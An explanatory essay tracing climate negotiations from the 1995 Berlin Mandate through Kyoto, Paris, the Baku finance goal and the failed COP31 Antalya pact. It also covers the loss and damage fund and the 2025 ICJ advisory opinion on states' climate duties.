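The UN climate convention gave Annex I countries only an aim, to return to 1990 emission levels. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, most parties accepted that this was too weak. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a bloc of countries threatened by rising seas, made the strongest demand, that Annex I countries cut their CO2 emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The oil exporters also belonged to the G77, but they opposed new targets for any country because any cut would reduce demand for oil. India bypassed them by gathering 72 developing countries behind a text that called for cuts by developed countries and ruled out new commitments for developing ones.

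The parties accepted both halves of that bargain. In a decision called the Berlin Mandate, they agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries, with dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and to "not introduce any new commitments" for other countries. India and China got the exemption they wanted, but the mandate did not promise the 20% cut that the small islands had sought.

### Brazil's formula

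In May 1997 Brazil proposed a way to set the targets. Annex I countries would together cut their emissions to 30% below 1990 levels by 2020, and each would do a share of the work in proportion to the warming it had caused:

country's cut = total cut × country's share of the group's warming

Suppose the group has two countries, P and Q, that each emit 100 million tonnes a year, so a 30% cut in their total is 60 million tonnes. P has burned coal for 150 years and has caused 80% of their combined warming, while Q industrialised recently and has caused 20%. P then has to cut 48 million tonnes and Q 12 million. If both had to cut by the same percentage, each would cut 30 million.

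Brazil's scientists estimated the shares in three steps. They added up each country's emissions year by year, reduced the total to allow for the CO2 that oceans and forests remove, and assumed that the temperature rises each year in proportion to what remains in the air. The last step was wrong because it implied that a tonne of CO2 keeps adding warmth for as long as it stays in the atmosphere. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so the warming from a tonne levels off after about a decade. The model therefore gave old emissions too much weight, and the scientists later revised it.

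The original calculation suggested that developing countries' annual emissions would catch up with those of Annex I in 2037, but that their contribution to warming would not catch up until 2147. Jones and colleagues, who include forests, methane and nitrous oxide, estimate that this contribution had already caught up by 2021. Part of the difference probably comes from the faulty step, and much of the rest from China's growth and the wider range of emissions counted.

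Brazil also proposed fining countries that exceeded their limits $10 for each excess tonne of carbon. The money would go into a Clean Development Fund for climate projects in developing countries. At Kyoto, negotiators turned the fine into the Clean Development Mechanism, which let Annex I countries pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets, so they could emit more at home.

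The parties did not use the warming formula at Kyoto and sent it to technical experts for further study. Brazil tried again at the 2013 COP in Warsaw, asking that the UN's climate science panel develop an agreed method for measuring historical contributions. The G77 and China supported the request, but developed countries blocked it.

### Kyoto and the US Senate

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators opposed any treaty with new emission limits for Annex I countries unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. They also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

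The Byrd–Hagel resolution was not legally binding, and the senators did not demand equal cuts from developing countries. A target that only slowed the growth of China's emissions might have satisfied some of them. But the United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the Senate votes for it, and the Berlin Mandate had ruled out any new target for China. The American delegation therefore went to Kyoto to negotiate a treaty that the Senate had rejected in advance.

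The G77 and China asked Annex I countries to cut their emissions by 7.5% by 2005, 15% by 2010 and 35% by 2020. In the Kyoto Protocol, these countries accepted a combined cut of at least 5% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The oil exporters had also persuaded the G77 to ask for compensation for income lost to climate policy. Annex I countries promised to "strive" to limit such effects.

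Developing countries kept their exemption in full. They refused New Zealand's proposal that they accept binding limits in a later period. China, India and others also defeated a draft article that would have let developing countries take on targets voluntarily, because they feared that rich countries would press them to volunteer. So South Korea and Singapore had no targets, although both were richer than several countries that had them.

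| | Kyoto target, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| European Community | −8% |
| United States | −7% |
| Japan, Canada | −6% |
| Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand | 0% |
| Norway | +1% |
| Australia | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% |

Negotiators set these numbers by bargaining, and past emissions had little influence. Australia, for example, had high emissions per person but obtained a target that let its emissions rise. Kyoto distinguished more strongly between the 1992 categories than any other climate treaty, but it did not adopt Brazil's proposal to differentiate countries by their contribution to warming.

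President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush abandoned it in March 2001, complaining that it "exempts 80 percent of the world". It entered into force without the United States in February 2005. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined to take targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The countries with targets for that period accounted for less than 15% of the world's emissions.

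### The $100 billion promise

China overtook the United States as the largest annual emitter in about 2006, and American governments of both parties then refused to discuss a treaty that left China out. For the Copenhagen summit of 2009, most developing countries still wanted a treaty like Kyoto. They asked for new binding targets for Annex I countries and for climate finance equal to 0.5–1% of those countries' national income, then roughly $200–400 billion a year.

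Early in the summit, Tuvalu, a Pacific country of low-lying atolls, proposed a new treaty alongside the Kyoto Protocol that would also place legal obligations on large developing countries. Developing countries split over the proposal, with other small islands and some African countries supporting it and China, India and Saudi Arabia opposing it. The small islands wanted to keep warming below 1.5°C, which was impossible if only the Annex I countries cut their emissions. China and India saw the proposal as an attempt to take away the exemption they had won in Berlin.

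On the last evening of the Copenhagen summit, President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote most of the final deal, the Copenhagen Accord. Developed countries would list their own targets in one appendix, and developing countries would list their own planned actions in another. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and others objected to a text that a few leaders had drafted in private, so the conference only "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it. A year later, the Cancún conference included the accord's main elements in a formal decision.

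Developed countries promised in the accord to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. They tied the promise to "meaningful mitigation actions" by developing countries and said the money would come from public and private sources. They did not agree on how much each country would give, so the group could break the promise without any single country having broken a commitment of its own.

Rich countries as a group broke their promise in the Copenhagen Accord to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022, the first year above the target. It counts loans at their full value, although recipients have to repay them, and loans made up about two thirds of the public money. Oxfam counted only grants and the benefit of below-market interest rates, and gave less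 credit for projects with only a partial climate purpose. It estimated the true value in 2022 at $28–35 billion. The OECD's figure fairly measures the promise as written, since the accord did not require grants, but Oxfam's is closer to what recipients gained.

### A treaty for everyone

At the Durban COP in 2011, the small islands and the least developed countries (LDCs), a UN category of about 45 very poor states, joined the European Union (EU) in calling for a treaty to bind all large emitters. India's environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, resisted and asked where equity had gone. The parties set a 2015 deadline for an agreement "with legal force" that would be "applicable to all Parties". In return, the EU accepted a second period of Kyoto targets.

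The Durban decision did not mention CBDR. The Americans wanted it left out because they thought it would bring back the exemption for China. Developing countries pointed out that the new agreement would be "under the Convention", so the convention's principles would still apply. In 2012 China, India, Saudi Arabia, Bolivia and others began negotiating together as the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC). They had little in common beyond wanting to preserve the division of 1992. For example, Bolivia's government blamed capitalism for climate change, while Saudi Arabia's depended on oil revenue.

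China and the United States worked out the Paris Agreement's wording of the principle. In November 2014, Obama announced that the United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, and Xi Jinping announced that China's CO2 emissions would peak around 2030. They said that the new agreement should reflect common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". China kept the 1992 formula, and the United States gained a clause that ties duties to circumstances, which change as a country grows richer or emits more. All parties accepted the wording in Lima a month later, and it appears in Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement as "in the light of different national circumstances".

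### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 contains no annex of countries. Every party must submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and a stronger one every five years. Parties must also pursue measures towards their targets, but a country that misses its own target does not breach the agreement.

Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement retains some differentiation. Under it, developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting their total emissions. Developing countries should strengthen their efforts, and the article encourages them to move to economy-wide targets over time. India first promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 33–35% between 2005 and 2030. If its economy tripled in that time, a 35% cut would still leave emissions at 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 times their 2005 level.

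One word in this article nearly stopped the agreement. In the final draft, which the French hosts released on the last day, developed countries "shall" take the lead, while developing countries "should" do more. "Shall" would have legally required developed countries to have a certain kind of target. Obama planned to join without a Senate vote, and his lawyers thought such a requirement would make one necessary. John Kerry, his secretary of state, told the French that the United States could not accept the text. After some hours of delay, a UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and nobody formally objected.

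Developing countries did secure binding language on finance. Under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to help them with mitigation and adaptation. The article describes this as a continuation of duties under the convention, which the US Senate had approved in 1992, so the wording was easier for the United States to accept. Article 9.1 sets no amount, and Article 9.2 only encourages other countries to contribute voluntarily.

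The small islands had worked for this outcome with some of their usual opponents. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, organised a High Ambition Coalition that included the EU, many African and Caribbean countries and eventually the United States. With the coalition's support, AOSIS and the LDCs got 1.5°C into the agreement as a limit to pursue, despite Saudi Arabia's resistance.

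The Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC) had failed to keep the Annex I division in the Paris Agreement, and some of them still regretted this ten years later. When Brazil asked governments at the 2025 COP how to celebrate the agreement's anniversary, the African Group, the Arab Group and China wanted to honour the Kyoto Protocol too (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 14 November 2025*, 2025).

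### Who counts as a contributor?

In Paris, governments had agreed to replace the $100 billion promise with a larger goal by 2025, and they did so at COP29 in Baku in November 2024. Developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year, and many wanted about $500 billion of it to come from developed countries' public budgets. Governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 from public and private sources, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also agreed that "all actors" should work towards the $1.3 trillion.

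The new figure is three times the old one, but inflation offsets part of the increase. If prices rise by 2% a year, $100 billion in 2009 is equivalent to about $167 billion in 2035, so the new goal would be worth about 1.8 times the old one in real terms. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, tried to object before the president declared the decision adopted, and then called the decision an "optical illusion".

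Developing countries had also argued over how to divide the money. The LDCs wanted at least $220 billion a year, the small island states wanted at least $39 billion, and both groups walked out of a meeting in protest at the draft. These amounts would have left $41 billion of the $300 billion for all other developing countries, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The final decision guaranteed neither amount.

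The dispute over who must pay goes back to Annex II, the 1992 list of countries with a duty to provide finance. It includes Portugal and Greece but not China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. In 2024 Switzerland proposed two tests for adding contributors. A country would qualify if it was one of the ten largest emitters and its income was above $22,000 per person, adjusted for local prices. It would also qualify if its past and present emissions totalled at least 250 tonnes per person and its income was above $40,000 per person.

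Both tests combine the fault and capacity readings of CBDR. The first threshold was close to China's income at the time, and the second was aimed at small rich states such as those in the Gulf. The tests are reasonable in outline, because they would apply to any country that met them rather than depending on a list from 1992. But the choice of thresholds determines which countries are covered. With a threshold of 300 tonnes per person, for example, China's cumulative emissions would be too low for the second test even if its income were high enough.

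China and the Gulf states answered that Article 9.1 places the duty on developed countries and that they are not developed countries. This reading of the treaty is hard to dispute. They also suspected that rich countries, which had been late with the first $100 billion, wanted new contributors so that they could pay less. The argument against them is that the list of developed countries no longer matches either reason for the duty, past emissions or wealth. China has emitted more in total than the EU, and Qatar is richer per person than most of the countries on the list.

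In Baku the parties kept contributions from developing countries voluntary, but let those countries' share of lending by development banks count towards the goal. China announced that it had provided and mobilised 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) for other developing countries since 2016. That is roughly $3 billion a year, or 1% of the new goal. The argument over China has so far been more about precedent than the amount, though a duty based on its present income and emissions would be far larger.

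### The American withdrawals

The country with the largest cumulative emissions has meanwhile been in and out of the treaties.

| Treaty | What the United States did | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed in 1998; Bush rejected it in 2001 | Never a party |
| Paris Agreement | Trump announced withdrawal in June 2017 and gave notice in November 2019 | Left on 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | Biden rejoined on his first day in office | Party again from 19 February 2021 |
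| Paris Agreement | Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025 | Left on 27 January 2026 |
| UNFCCC | Trump ordered withdrawal on 7 January 2026 | Effective one year after the UN receives formal notice |

Under the one-year rule in Article 25 of the UNFCCC, the United States could not leave the convention before January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP31 failure* (2026), it was still a party to the convention during the Antalya talks, but no longer to the Paris Agreement, and sent no delegation. Leaving the convention would be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention may join the agreement. American lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new vote in the Senate.

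The withdrawals also reduce the number of countries that Article 9.1 binds. The Biden administration estimated that American climate finance reached about $11 billion in 2024. The other contributors have not agreed to replace that money, and the $300 billion goal sets no share for any country.

### The pact that failed in Antalya

COP31 closed on 22 November 2026, more than 44 hours late. The parties adopted many technical decisions but not the "Antalya Pact", the summit's cover decision. A cover decision is a political statement that sums up what governments have agreed. A COP does not have to produce one, but according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*, this was the first time since Copenhagen that the parties had failed to adopt one at the end of a summit.

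In their first draft, Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, asked countries to phase out fossil fuels faster and included a figure of $120 billion a year by 2035 for adaptation. They later removed both. Their final draft recalled "in its entirety" the outcome of the 2023 COP in Dubai, where governments had agreed to transition away from fossil fuels, but did not repeat that wording. It also included a goal for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035, and an aspiration to capture billions of tonnes of CO2 a year from power stations and factories.

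The EU and the United Kingdom refused to endorse this text. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) also lists Norway, Panama and a coalition of least developed countries as objectors, and Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* adds the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize. They objected to the missing words and to the emphasis on carbon capture, which they thought would help prolong the use of fossil fuels.

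Saudi Arabia took the opposite position on both points, refusing any mention of fossil fuels and insisting on carbon capture. Russia also opposed mentioning fossil fuels. In *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse*, a Reuters report published by MarineLink, negotiators said the Saudis had regular access to the presidency while other delegations struggled to get meetings. Turkey denied favouring anyone. Several negotiators also thought the absence of the United States had helped Saudi Arabia, because Washington and Beijing had often brokered compromises at earlier summits, as they did in 2014.

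The consensus rule gave each side a veto. Saudi Arabia and Russia used theirs during the drafting to keep the words out, and the EU and the vulnerable countries then used theirs against the final text. At most earlier COPs, the EU and the vulnerable countries had accepted a weak text to keep the process going. Some negotiators thought the presidency was counting on the EU to do so again, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Business Standard.

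### How many countries wanted the words?

The countries that wanted fossil fuels in the pact claimed the support of about 130 governments, and MarineLink reports a letter to that effect. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) dispute the number in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation generally sympathetic to the G77, and rely on unnamed negotiators. They say the LMDC, the Arab Group, the African Group and some of the small islands and LDCs, more than 100 developing countries by their count, did not support the demand. They blame the EU for the collapse.

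The two counts cannot both be right about the same demand, since 130 and 100 add up to more than the 198 parties. The two sides may have been counting support for different demands. Chatterjee and Kung describe a demand for a roadmap for how the world would give up fossil fuels, while the Hindustan Times describes a narrower demand to restate what governments had agreed in Dubai. A government could support the restatement but oppose a roadmap. The blocs also overlap and do not bind their members, so a country may sign a letter that its bloc would not.

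Reporters also disagree about the roles of China and India. Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026) lists them with Saudi Arabia among the countries that got the phase-out wording removed from the first draft. The Hindustan Times names only Saudi Arabia and Russia as resisting stronger language. India was not among the countries that caused the final text to fail.

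### Where developing countries parted

Speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, India said the group had reservations about equity but was prepared to go ahead. The draft acknowledged that past CO2 emissions had used up at least four fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5°C, and India's representative asked, "Whose emissions?" The group wanted the pact to link developed countries' historical responsibility to the approaching breach of the limit. It also thought that new global targets, such as the one for electricity, did not reflect common but differentiated responsibilities enough.

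The Marshall Islands could make the same argument with more force, since they have emitted almost nothing and may lose much of their land. Their envoy, Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, complained that richer partners had come with "empty hands", but she also refused a text that did not name fossil fuels. A pact that assigned blame correctly would have done little for her country if it let others keep burning those fuels.

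Saudi Arabia also used historical responsibility to defend its position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *السعودية تدافع عن تعدد الحلول المناخية وتتمسك بإبقاء الخيارات مفتوحة* quotes its delegate Mohammad Ayoub, who spoke for the Arab Group, as saying that Arab countries had caused less than 2% of historical emissions and other groups 55%. Arab countries have about 6% of the world's people, so by his figures their share of emissions is well below their share of population. But the group includes Somalia and Yemen as well as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so its average hides the Gulf states' very high emissions per person. A low share of past emissions is also a reason to pay less or cut later, not to keep the words "fossil fuels" out of a text.

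The African Group cared most about adaptation. At COP30 in Brazil, governments had called for at least a tripling of adaptation finance by 2035 without saying from what level. Tripling would mean $60 billion from a baseline of $20 billion, or $120 billion from a baseline of $40 billion. At COP31 in Antalya, the African Group sought an agreed baseline and the $120 billion figure, but got neither. Ghana's minister Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings said that a commitment without a baseline "cannot be called finance", according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*.

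| | Position on fossil fuels | Position on finance | Response to the final pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Name them | Ruled out new money before the talks | Rejected it |
| Marshall Islands | Name them | Wanted more | Rejected it |
| LDCs | Divided | Wanted more | A coalition of them objected |
| African Group | Did not back a roadmap, according to Chatterjee and Kung | $120 billion a year for adaptation, with a baseline | Criticised it, mainly on finance |
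| LMDC | Put equity first | Wanted developed countries to meet their duty | Ready to go ahead |
| Saudi Arabia and the Arab Group | Do not name them | $120 billion a year for adaptation | Criticised it on finance and trade |
| Russia | Do not name them | Attacked the EU's loans | – |

The finance column still follows the division between North and South fairly well. The fossil fuel column does not, because it depends on whether a country sells oil, burns a lot of coal or fears rising seas. Russia is an Annex I country, but it sided with Saudi Arabia and repeated a complaint made by Southern countries. According to ABC Color's *Arabia Saudí cuestiona al grupo de expertos climáticos* (2026), its delegate said that two thirds of the EU's climate aid consisted of loans at market interest rates. Russia was never in Annex II and has no duty to provide finance.

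The Centre for Science and Environment, where Agarwal and Narain wrote their pamphlet, still sees Antalya mainly as a North–South conflict. It emphasises developed countries' resistance on adaptation, finance and support for workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels (Down To Earth, 2026). Some campaigners went further and called the EU's stand on fossil fuels a "smokescreen" for its refusal to pay, according to Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The EU did refuse to pay more, but the $120 billion was gone from the draft before the last weekend, so the EU did not need to reject the pact to avoid it. The smokescreen theory also doesn't explain why the Marshall Islands, which wanted the money, rejected the pact too.

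Developing countries were most united over the finance duty in Article 9.1. They had been trying to get it discussed as a separate item since at least 2025. That year, the parties could not agree even on how to put it on the agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). In Antalya, developing countries wanted a two-year programme of talks centred on the article. Climate finance became a formal agenda item despite the EU's resistance, and the parties adopted a decision on the programme, but they did not agree on what the programme should cover.

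## Why is there a loss and damage fund but no agreed liability?

Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement requires rich countries to fund mitigation and adaptation, but not loss and damage, the harm that remains despite both. Developing countries have wanted money for this harm since 1991. They have had a fund for it since 2022, but rich countries' contributions are voluntary. Rich countries agreed to the fund on condition that it did not make them liable (legally bound to pay) for the harm.

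### The insurance pool of 1991

In December 1991, while governments were negotiating the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an insurance scheme on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). Robert Van Lierop, an American civil rights lawyer who represented Vanuatu at the UN, led the effort as AOSIS's first chair, according to Carbon Brief. Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer, did most of the drafting, according to *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law* (Toussaint, 2023).

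Under the scheme, developed countries would pay into a pool that compensated small islands and low-lying coastal countries for losses from rising seas. AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) contains the formula for dividing the bill:

contribution = total bill × ½ × (country's share of the group's income + country's share of the group's CO2 emissions)

Income here means gross national product, and both shares come from the year before the payment. Suppose two developed countries, R and S, must raise $1,000 million. R has 60% of their combined income and 40% of their combined emissions, and S has the reverse, so each pays $500 million. If S cuts its emissions enough to lower its share to 50%, it pays $450 million and R pays $550 million. AOSIS pointed out that the formula would therefore give rich countries a reason to emit less.

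Greenhouse Development Rights later used a similar average, but it counted emissions since 1990. AOSIS counted a single recent year, so a country that had burned coal for a century and then stopped would have paid only according to its income. Toussaint thinks the drafters probably copied this from the international fund for oil spills, which bases its charges on the oil received in the previous year, rather than choosing it to avoid the quarrel over historical blame.

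The drafters avoided liability on purpose. Treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents usually have two layers. The shipowner or reactor operator pays first, up to a limit, and victims do not have to prove fault. A shared fund then covers damage above the limit. AOSIS adopted only the shared fund, so that it could pay a flooded island without anyone deciding who had caused the flooding. Wilford thought ordinary tests of liability would not work because it was too hard to trace the damage to particular countries.

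The scheme had other protections for the countries that would pay. They would owe nothing for at least ten years after the convention took effect, and after that they would pay only if the sea had risen by an agreed amount or was rising at an agreed rate. An island could claim only if the sea had also risen far enough on its own coast. The pool would not cover commercially insured property, and its managers would consider whether the island could reasonably have prevented the loss with the money available to it. AOSIS thought there might be no claims for several decades. If the pool earned 5% a year above inflation, each dollar would grow to $4.30 in thirty years.

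This cautious proposal asked much less of rich countries than Bolivia later did. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991) includes it in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. Industrialised countries opposed it, and the final convention mentions insurance only in passing, in Article 4.8. Toussaint describes a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in early 1992 at which the G77 group of developing countries, led by India, China and Brazil, softened its language on guilt and dropped a paragraph that would have obliged the North to pay compensation. The group wanted the United States, then the largest emitter, to join the treaty.

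### From Warsaw to paragraph 51

The small islands tried again when AOSIS (2008) proposed a mechanism with separate parts for insurance, compensation and risk management. AOSIS (2012) returned to the idea, objecting that existing work on disaster risk left many climate hazards "completely unaddressed".

The parties established the Warsaw International Mechanism at the 2013 COP, which opened days after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. Its executive committee gathers knowledge about loss and damage, coordinates the organisations that work on it and promotes "action and support". The committee has no money to pay for losses, so the islands gained a place to discuss the problem but not the compensation they had wanted since 1991.

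At the Paris talks in 2015, developing countries wanted loss and damage to have its own article, separate from adaptation. The United States feared that such an article would lead to lawsuits. As a compromise, the parties recognised the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage in Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, but added in paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

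Paragraph 51 only prevents a country from using Article 8 to claim compensation. It does not cancel claims under other rules of international law, though people often assume it does. Several Pacific states declared when they joined the Paris Agreement that they were not giving up their rights to such claims. Some small island states had made similar declarations about the convention in 1992. The paragraph has affected negotiations more than legal rights, because developed countries have insisted on similar wording ever since.

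### A fund with a disclaimer

At the 2021 COP in Glasgow, the G77 and China asked for a loss and damage fund, but developed countries agreed only to more talks. The next summer, floods covered large parts of Pakistan, which was then chairing the G77. At COP27 in Egypt in November 2022, the parties put funding for loss and damage on the formal agenda for the first time, after the conference president read out an assurance that the discussion would "not involve liability or compensation". Two weeks later, they agreed to create the fund.

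The decision also mentions wider "funding arrangements", because some rich countries preferred other ways to help. One was the Global Shield, an insurance scheme that the G7 launched with a group of vulnerable countries at the same summit. Toussaint reports that 65% of the first $300 million in pledges for loss and damage went to the Shield. Subsidised insurance can pay quickly after a storm, but the payments tend to be small. After Hurricane Irma, a regional insurance scheme paid Antigua and Barbuda $6.79 million, about 3% of the cost of rebuilding Barbuda. Vulnerable countries may also have to pay the premiums, which Avinash Persaud called "victim pays, just in instalments" when he was climate finance envoy for Barbados.

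Governments approved the design of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) on the first day of COP28 in Dubai, in November 2023. The hardest dispute had been over whether the World Bank should run the fund's secretariat, as the United States and other rich countries wanted. Developing countries objected that the United States is the bank's largest shareholder and that the bank mostly makes loans. They conditionally accepted the bank as host for an initial four years. The bank also holds the fund's money as trustee, but the fund's own board decides who gets it.

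Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the fund's board, and developed countries hold 12. The board decides by consensus, or by a four-fifths majority if consensus fails. That takes 21 votes if all 26 members vote, so developing countries cannot approve a grant on their own, and any six members can block one. Holding most of the seats gives developing countries influence over the agenda more than control of the money.

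No country has a legal duty to contribute to the fund. In the Dubai decision, the parties urged developed countries to provide support and encouraged others to do so voluntarily. They set no funding target and no formula for sharing the cost, and they repeated that the arrangements do not involve liability or compensation. The fund serves both the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. Some developing countries had worried that putting it under the Paris Agreement alone would tie it to paragraph 51 and weaken its link to common but differentiated responsibilities. Serving both treaties keeps the fund connected to that principle, but nobody has used the principle to calculate what a country should pay.

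Developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change may apply to the fund. The parties did not list them, which avoided a fight over whether a middle-income country such as Pakistan qualifies. According to FRLD's *The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage Launches Call* (2025), the first round covers sudden disasters and slow changes such as rising seas. Countries can ask for money directly or through organisations that other climate funds have already approved. Grants range from $5 million to $20 million, and the board has reserved at least half the money for small islands and the least developed countries.

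### About one day's damage

The fund had paid out nothing by the start of COP31 in November 2026, four years after governments agreed to create it. The table compares the fund's resources with what countries have requested and with one estimate of need.

| | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $822 million | November 2026 |
| Grant contributions recorded | $630 million | March 2026 |
| Received, according to ActionAid | under $500 million | July 2026 |
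| Set aside for the first round of grants | $342 million | July 2026 |
| Earmarked for a country | $20 million, for Nepal | October 2026 |
| Paid out | $0 | November 2026 |
| Requested | about $2.8 billion | July 2026 |
| Estimated cost of loss and damage in developing countries | $290–580 billion a year | 2030 |

The first two contribution figures come from Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. The second is probably the part of the pledges that countries have signed agreements for. Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) attributes the lower figure to ActionAid, a campaigning charity.

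The United Arab Emirates is the largest contributor, with $100 million, although it and the other Gulf states have no duty to provide climate finance. Germany is second, with $98 million. The United States pledged $17.5 million at the start, about 2% of the present total of $822 million, and left the board in 2025. Under the 1991 formula, it would owe about half of the total, or some $410 million, because it has roughly half of the income and half of the CO2 emissions of the Annex II countries.

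By the June deadline, 119 countries had submitted 176 requests. They asked for about 80% of the $3.5 billion maximum, but this total is a poor measure of how much they need because each request was capped at $20 million. In response, the board increased the first round's budget from $250 million to $342 million, according to FRLD (2026), and postponed its decisions until December to compare more requests. The larger budget covers about 12% of what countries asked for.

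Philstar's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that the board judged only four projects ready in July, in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti, and has promised to award $92 million in December. The $92 million figure may be unreliable, because it equals the amount by which the board raised the allocation, and four grants could total at most $80 million. Pakistan's board member told Dawn in July that he expected about a dozen approvals.

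The $290–580 billion estimate comes from economic models and depends heavily on their assumptions about warming and adaptation. Hindustan Times' *First tranche of Loss and Damage fund ready to be disbursed* adds that the same researchers expect at least $1 trillion a year by 2050. The low estimate works out to about $795 million a day, so everything governments have pledged since 2023 would cover roughly one day of losses.

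In August 2026 an avalanche of ice and rock caused floods in Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Nepal asked the loss and damage fund for help on 31 August, and the fund's board earmarked $20 million on 22 October. Nepal's government put the cost of reconstruction at $4.78 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026), so the grant would cover about 0.4% of it. Nepal still has to submit a proposal before it can receive any money.

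Board members then argued about what the decision meant for later ones. The EU's Jan Dusik said it was not a precedent, though the fund could learn from it. Pakistan's Ali Tauqeer Sheikh answered, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning". The disagreement matters because a country that could count on money after every disaster would have something close to an entitlement. If the board decides each time, contributors keep more control over what they pay for.

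### What the World Court decided

While negotiators were designing a fund without liability, Vanuatu sought a legal ruling on liability. In March 2023 it persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are when states fail to do this and cause significant harm. The 15 judges answered unanimously in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, but other courts and many governments treat them as authoritative accounts of the law.

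The International Court of Justice first considered where states' climate duties come from. It found them in the climate treaties, but also in other environmental treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding. The court thereby rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties contained all the relevant rules, so a country that followed them had met all its duties.

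The most important customary rule is that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from significantly damaging the environment of other states. Some governments wanted to limit this rule to direct harm, such as a paper mill polluting a shared river, because climate change results from the combined emissions of every country. The judges applied it to greenhouse gases anyway. Customary rules bind countries outside the treaties, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) explains, so the United States will still have this duty after it leaves the UN climate convention.

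The duty requires a state to take all the measures that a careful government in its position would take, a standard the judges called "stringent". A state does not breach this duty of conduct merely because its emissions do harm.

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities helps to determine how much care a state must take. The judges used it to interpret states' other duties, including those in customary law, and did not treat it as a separate duty to pay. They counted past and present emissions, along with current capabilities, among the reasons to treat states differently. This is more than the United States had accepted in its 2024 statement to the Court. But the judges also held that a state's status as developed or developing can change with its circumstances, which weakens the argument that China and Qatar permanently keep the lighter duties they were given in 1992.

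A state owes reparation only if it has done something wrongful. The Court declined some participants' request to consider lawful activities that caused serious damage. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, the judges concluded that producing and consuming fossil fuels "may constitute an internationally wrongful act attributable to that state". The wrongful act is the government's failure to take proper care to control the emissions. A state in breach must stop and, where necessary, guarantee not to repeat the breach. It may also have to restore what was lost, pay compensation or offer "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. The duties to stop and to give guarantees apply without proof of damage, but compensation requires it.

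The Court did not decide when the duty to limit emissions began. It said the answer could depend on when the customary rules emerged, whether a treaty applied at the time, and when scientists understood the problem well enough. This is a legal version of the argument about people who did not know they were doing harm. If the duty began around 1990, a large share of the CO2 that Europe and the United States have emitted would probably give rise to no claim.

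### Proving the link

Arab News' *World's top court paves way for climate reparations* reports that a country seeking compensation must also show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. The country has to show first that climate change caused at least part of the damage, and then how much of the damage is due to a particular state or group of states. The judges accepted that the second step is harder for climate change than for local pollution, but not that it is impossible. They left it for courts to decide case by case.

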